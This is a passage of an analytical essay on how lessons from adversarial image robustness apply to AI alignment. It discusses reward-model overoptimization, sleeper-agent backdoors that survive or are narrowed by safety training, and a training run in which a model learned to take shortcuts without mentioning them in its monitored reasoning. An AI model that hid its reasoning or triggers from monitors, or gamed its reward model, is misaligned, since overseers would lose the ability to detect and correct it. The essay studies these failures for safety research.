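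A long record of failed attempts also remains a good guide to what is practical. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything better than exhaustive search. The faster of its two versions needs 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm tries every possibility. Researchers had concluded from decades of failure that no subexponential algorithm existed, which was wrong, but the weaker conclusion that nobody would find one worth running has held so far.

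In October, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman used a key idea from an Anthropic model to disprove two other long-standing conjectures by similarly small margins. One concerned 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The other concerned finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network. The best methods had taken about n² and n³ time, and many researchers believed that no substantial improvement was possible. The new methods reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first change would save about 1% of the work, ignoring constant factors.

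One hardness claim had a different outcome. In the same month, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which states that a certain approximation problem is NP-hard. Researchers had failed for more than twenty years to find a fast algorithm for that problem, and the proof shows that none exists unless P equals NP. OpenAI's results did not resolve P versus NP, which Aaronson says was "surely not for lack of trying".

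How well the failed defenses support a claim of intractability depends on the claim. "No classifier can exceed 75% at 8/255" sets a sharp boundary, like the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a small advance would refute it. The failures better support the looser claim that "nobody will soon match people on attacked images at reasonable cost." Even so, the robustness record has nothing like the near misses in complexity theory, where independent lines of work stopped at the same place. Most broken defenses never came near a boundary, because attackers reduced their accuracy to that of an undefended network under attack.

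### What cheap research does to the record

A record of failed attempts reflects the people who tried and the tools they had. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 open mathematical problems, including many that communities of mathematicians had worked on for years. According to Aaronson, the company had tried its model on about 4,000 problems, giving each a single attempt of about three hours. That is a success rate of nearly 10%, when the record of human attempts alone might have suggested a rate close to zero.

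Other figures are lower or harder to interpret. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems one attempt each, with a budget of $300, at 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. Bloom had picked the problems for difficulty and interest from those still open in August, after AI had solved several others. A solution also counted only as a formal proof, which can take more effort than the underlying argument. The success rate could therefore be much higher on a broader set of problems.

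Adamczewski and Bloom also quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." Willison (2026) had the same reservation about ten results that OpenAI released in August. Each problem had gone at least a decade without progress on its main question, and each solution cost less than $2,000, but OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. In robustness research, reporting is instead biased toward broken defenses.

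Records of AI failure can also go out of date quickly. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes a quantum computing problem that had been open since Yuen's own partial result in 2016. Yuen made little progress on it with GPT 5.5. About a month later, OpenAI had a proof from a newer model, starting where Yuen's paper left off.

Cheap research raises both unknowns in the Bayesian example, p and the number of attempts. A higher p makes past failures by people a poorer forecast of the next attempt. More attempts could eventually make failure more informative than it has ever been. If automated researchers tried tens of thousands of different defenses and none worked, the logarithmic model would justify real pessimism. The attempts would have to differ, because a thousand runs of one model may share the same blind spots, as the defenders of 2018 did. A single failed run means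 little. If a model solves a solvable problem 10% of the time, one failure raises the probability that the problem is unsolvable from 50% to only about 53%.

The success rate in mathematics does not carry over directly to robustness. Most well-posed conjectures can be proved or refuted, so a model usually has something to find, whereas a robust classifier of photographs might not exist. Mathematicians also have a reliable test of success, because Lean rejects a wrong proof however convincing it looks, and a model can try again until a proof passes. Designers of defenses have no equivalent, because a defense passes the usual test whenever the attack is too weak. An automated researcher that optimized against a fixed set of attacks could produce thousands of defenses like those of 2018.

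Automated attackers would have to improve at the same time, and the best agents' scores on published defenses suggest that they are. Certified defenses do not depend on better attackers, because a computer can check a certificate without searching for an attack. Cheap research may therefore make faster progress on certified accuracy than on the uncertified benchmark that most of the field has followed.

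## Alignment problems in which a search process looks for failures

A problem has adversarial structure when some process selects the cases on which a learned component fails. The process may be a user typing jailbreaks, an optimizer, or the model itself, and no one has to intend harm. Suppose a program scores answers and wildly overrates one in 60,000. Someone who checks a few hundred random answers will probably miss the error, but someone who generates 60,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of picking an overrated answer.

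Jailbreaks have this structure, and so do three problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend:

- Developers train language models to earn high scores from a second network, the reward model. Training may find answers that score well but are bad.
- Developers use adversarial training to remove misbehavior that a model shows only in rare circumstances. Training may never reach those circumstances.
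- Developers read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Training may teach the model to misbehave without writing about it.

How far the evidence from image classifiers carries over to each problem depends on five questions:

1. Who moves last, the designer or the process that searches for failures?
2. How freely can the searcher query the component or use its gradients?
3. What failure rate is tolerable?
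4. May the designer let the component abstain, or redesign the task?
5. Can anyone define failure well enough to check for it?

| Question | Image benchmark | Reward model | Hidden misbehavior | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves last? | The attacker | The designer, who can stop or retrain | The model, once in use | The training process, if it penalizes the reasoning |
| Queries and gradients | Unlimited | A score for every answer tried | The designer has both, but not the trigger | A score for every attempt |
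| Tolerable failure rate | Close to zero | Moderate, if errors do little harm | Close to zero | Moderate, if the misbehavior recurs |
| Abstain or redesign? | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Definable failure? | Yes | Only through a stand-in for human judgment | Only if someone knows what to look for | Only in tests with known shortcuts |

The image benchmark favors the attacker on every question except the last. In *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini says that to an attacker, 70% accuracy means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 76%.

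### Optimizing against a reward model

To build a reward model, a developer asks people which of two answers they prefer and trains a network to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this optimization goes too far. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labeled by the gold model, then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

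They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Their measure of distance, d, is the square root of the KL divergence, which describes how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. Best-of-60,000 sampling corresponds to a d of about 3.2. The gain in the gold score followed these formulas:

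best-of-n: d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from runs with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold score fell.

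Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This resembles an adversarial example because the optimizer moves toward inputs on which the proxy is wrong. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score would rise on average by half as much as the proxy's score.

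However, optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount, which still ranks every answer correctly. With other errors, true quality may decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

Later work found over-optimization outside the original setup. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that training against reward models that grade each step of a model's reasoning produced near-perfect scores while the accuracy of the answers stagnated.

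In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using a cheap language model to grade each answer against a list of criteria. A stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much, periodically graded the same models on questions outside the training data. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the cheap judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Randomly ignoring about half of the criteria at each training step reduced that fall only to 16.4 points.

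More preference data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treated the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a designer has M comparisons and limits the KL divergence to K, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly:

σ · √(2 · min(K, log M))

The log M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many random draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. In experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase over which √(log M) grows by only 40%. The best true reward grew about as the formula predicts, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well.

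These results are less discouraging than they look because the designer here, unlike the designer of an image classifier, runs the optimizer and can stop it. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing distance from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early. The designer can also collect new comparisons partway through and retrain the reward model. If the optimization covers its distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula predicts an extra gain of β·d·log k, assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round. Gao and colleagues did not test that assumption.

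Stopping at the right time requires a trustworthy measure of quality. Outside the laboratory there is no gold model to provide one, and human judges can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### Adversarial training of the reward model

Designers can also try to make the reward model itself robust. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a language model to write answers that one reward model rated highly and another rated very low. Human judges confirmed that the attack had fooled three leading reward models in 79% to 100% of the cases they examined. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

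The researchers added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as bad examples, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds their attack no longer worked. Language models trained against the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as before. The best quality they reached rose only slightly, so the procedure mainly delayed over-optimization. It took about three times as much compute as ordinary training.

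Adversarial training on images needs almost no new labeling, because a slightly altered picture of a cat usually still shows a cat. No such rule covers arbitrary text, so Bukharin and colleagues assumed that an answer is bad if the two reward models disagree sharply about it. In a test with a gold model, disagreement predicted low quality well for the attacker's answers (a correlation of −0.70) but hardly at all for ordinary ones (−0.05). The method also misses any error that both reward models share. An optimizer searching for high scores can still find those errors, so the failure of this attack after two rounds is only weak evidence that the reward model is robust.

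### A theorem about fixed objectives

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer structural evidence that the problem gets worse with capability. They consider an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Suppose the designer wants the average true value to stay above a safety threshold V. Under their assumptions, the proxy must then contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

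(1/a) · D(V ‖ v)

Here v is roughly the true value that results from maximizing an arbitrary objective, and D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The number a is a capable agent's highest chance of bringing about any one outcome named in advance. The proxy has to single out a safe outcome and include about 1/a alternatives, because most outcomes will turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives.

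The size of the bound depends heavily on v. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and a equal to one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or less than 300 megabytes, which is far less than a large language model's training text. The bound reaches terabytes per outcome only if v is astronomically small.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Human preferences are surely more regular than that. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI system, just as nobody had tested the assumptions of the image theorems on photographs in 2018.

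Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a proxy with very little information can still improve on the starting point if the designer limits the optimization enough. Their result therefore counts against optimizing a fixed objective without limit, but not against stopping early or continuing to revise the objective.

### Adversarial training against hidden misbehavior

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoored language models, which they called sleeper agents, to see whether safety training would remove the backdoors. One model was trained to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive training on good examples, reinforcement learning from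 human feedback, and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

This can happen because adversarial training corrects only the failures it finds. If the designer's prompts set off the misbehavior without containing the exact trigger, the model can reduce its training loss either by stopping the misbehavior entirely or by misbehaving on a narrower set of prompts. The designer sees the same good behavior in both cases.

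In these problems the designer, rather than the attacker as in the image problem, searches for failures. The designer has full access to the model, but the real trigger appears only after the search is over. A search that finds no failures is as inconclusive as a weak attack that fails to break an image defense.

A later replication with two Llama models, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that whether training removes a backdoor depends on the model, the optimizer used to plant the backdoor, and whether the data used to plant it included written reasoning. Some of these effects were the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had reported. In *political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, the trigger was the user's political leaning, and adversarial training on a small, narrow set of unwanted behaviors substantially reduced unwanted behavior in general. The 2024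 result therefore shows that adversarial training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that it usually fails.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the search for a trigger in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Their method uses PGD to alter the numbers that pass between a network's layers, within an ℓ2 limit, to make a harmful answer more likely. It then trains the model to give a harmless answer despite these changes. The designer needs examples of the harmful behavior but need not know what triggers it.

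They tested the method on five models in which other researchers had planted keyword backdoors. A reward model scored how harmless the answers were when the keyword was present. For the keyword "SpyL4bb", the score was −6.95 at first, −1.27 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.78 after fine-tuning with the new method. For "ILoveAppleJuice", the scores were −4.59, −4.34 and 0.00.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the sleeper-agent problem, which goes beyond their evidence. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the designers knew roughly what kind of misbehavior to look for. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. Repeated training on two examples then restored, on average, 60% of the lost performance with the new method and 75% without it, which suggests that much of the knowledge had remained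 in the models.

Attempted removal can also change a backdoor instead of eliminating it. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes a removal method for classifiers that redirects the trigger to a different wrong class. The method passes the usual test, which checks only whether the trigger still causes the original error. Researchers could check the results of all these experiments because they knew the trigger, but a developer worried about misbehavior that nobody planted can't check this way.

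### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The penalty reduced open discussion of shortcuts but increased the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them.

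The training process does the searching here. It scores every attempt and reinforces whatever scores well, including shortcuts that go unpenalized because the detector misses them. A better detector would catch more shortcuts, but training would then favor the ones it still missed. The developer is in a similar position to someone who publishes a detector for adversarial images and lets attackers practice against it.

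But the designer can change the task by leaving the written reasoning out of the reward and using it only for monitoring. Training then no longer selects directly for reasoning that gets past the monitor, although pressure on the final answers may still affect what the model writes. Developers can also tolerate a higher failure rate from a monitor than from an image classifier. If a model takes the same kind of shortcut thousands of times, a monitor that flags one case in a hundred will still alert the developer. It will not help with a seriously harmful action that the model takes only once.

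### Choosing problems that robustness does not block

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini advises alignment researchers to avoid any problem that is a "strict superset" of adversarial examples, meaning one they cannot solve without solving adversarial examples too. Given the field's record, he expects anyone who takes on such a problem to lose. He grants that defenses for text might be easier to build, because text has far fewer dimensions than images. But he says he can tell within two days whether an image defense works, and he doubts anyone can do the same for a language model.

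His advice applies best where the searcher moves last and can try freely, and where a single failure is intolerable. Hidden misbehavior in a very capable model comes closest to meeting these conditions. Optimizing against a reward model is different as long as the designer controls the optimizer, but that advantage could disappear. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may no longer hold once models are capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model.

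Carlini also defends studying the worst case. He argues that if an attacker cannot make a model deceive its users, the model will not deceive them by chance. However, an attacker's success shows that a failure exists, not that ordinary use or training will ever reach it, so worst-case robustness may not be necessary for safety against such failures.

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini's median prediction is that models will stay about as vulnerable as they are now and engineers will build systems that tolerate the models' mistakes. Companies already guard against human mistakes this way, for example by requiring a second programmer to approve new code. Similarly, a program outside the model could stop a web-browsing agent from typing into any password field, whatever the model wrote. Carlini concedes that the rule would miss a website with a nonstandard password box.

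Such limits make each failure less harmful, so a higher failure rate is tolerable. They work best when a simple rule is enough to identify the dangerous action, and help less when the harm lies in the answer itself, such as working instructions for a weapon.

Detection can also let the defender move last. Suppose each attempt to misuse a model has a 1% chance of success. An attacker with 500 attempts is almost certain to succeed. If a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, and the company permanently bans the attacker after the first catch, the chance of any success falls to about 5%.

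That calculation assumes that the attacker cannot open another account or practice on a private copy, and that successful attempts are as easy to detect as failed ones. The last assumption may not hold, because adaptive attackers fooled image classifiers and their detectors together. Detection also helps little if the first successful attack does irreversible damage.

Leaving some models easy to fool could even be useful. If a model had secretly broken into a server, investigators might be able to jailbreak it into revealing what it had done. Developers would still want robust reward models and monitors, but might prefer the main model not to be robust. Outsiders could exploit the same weakness, so this would be safest for a model that only its developers can access. The benefit might also be brief, because a model capable enough to need this kind of questioning might soon be able to train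 itself to resist it.
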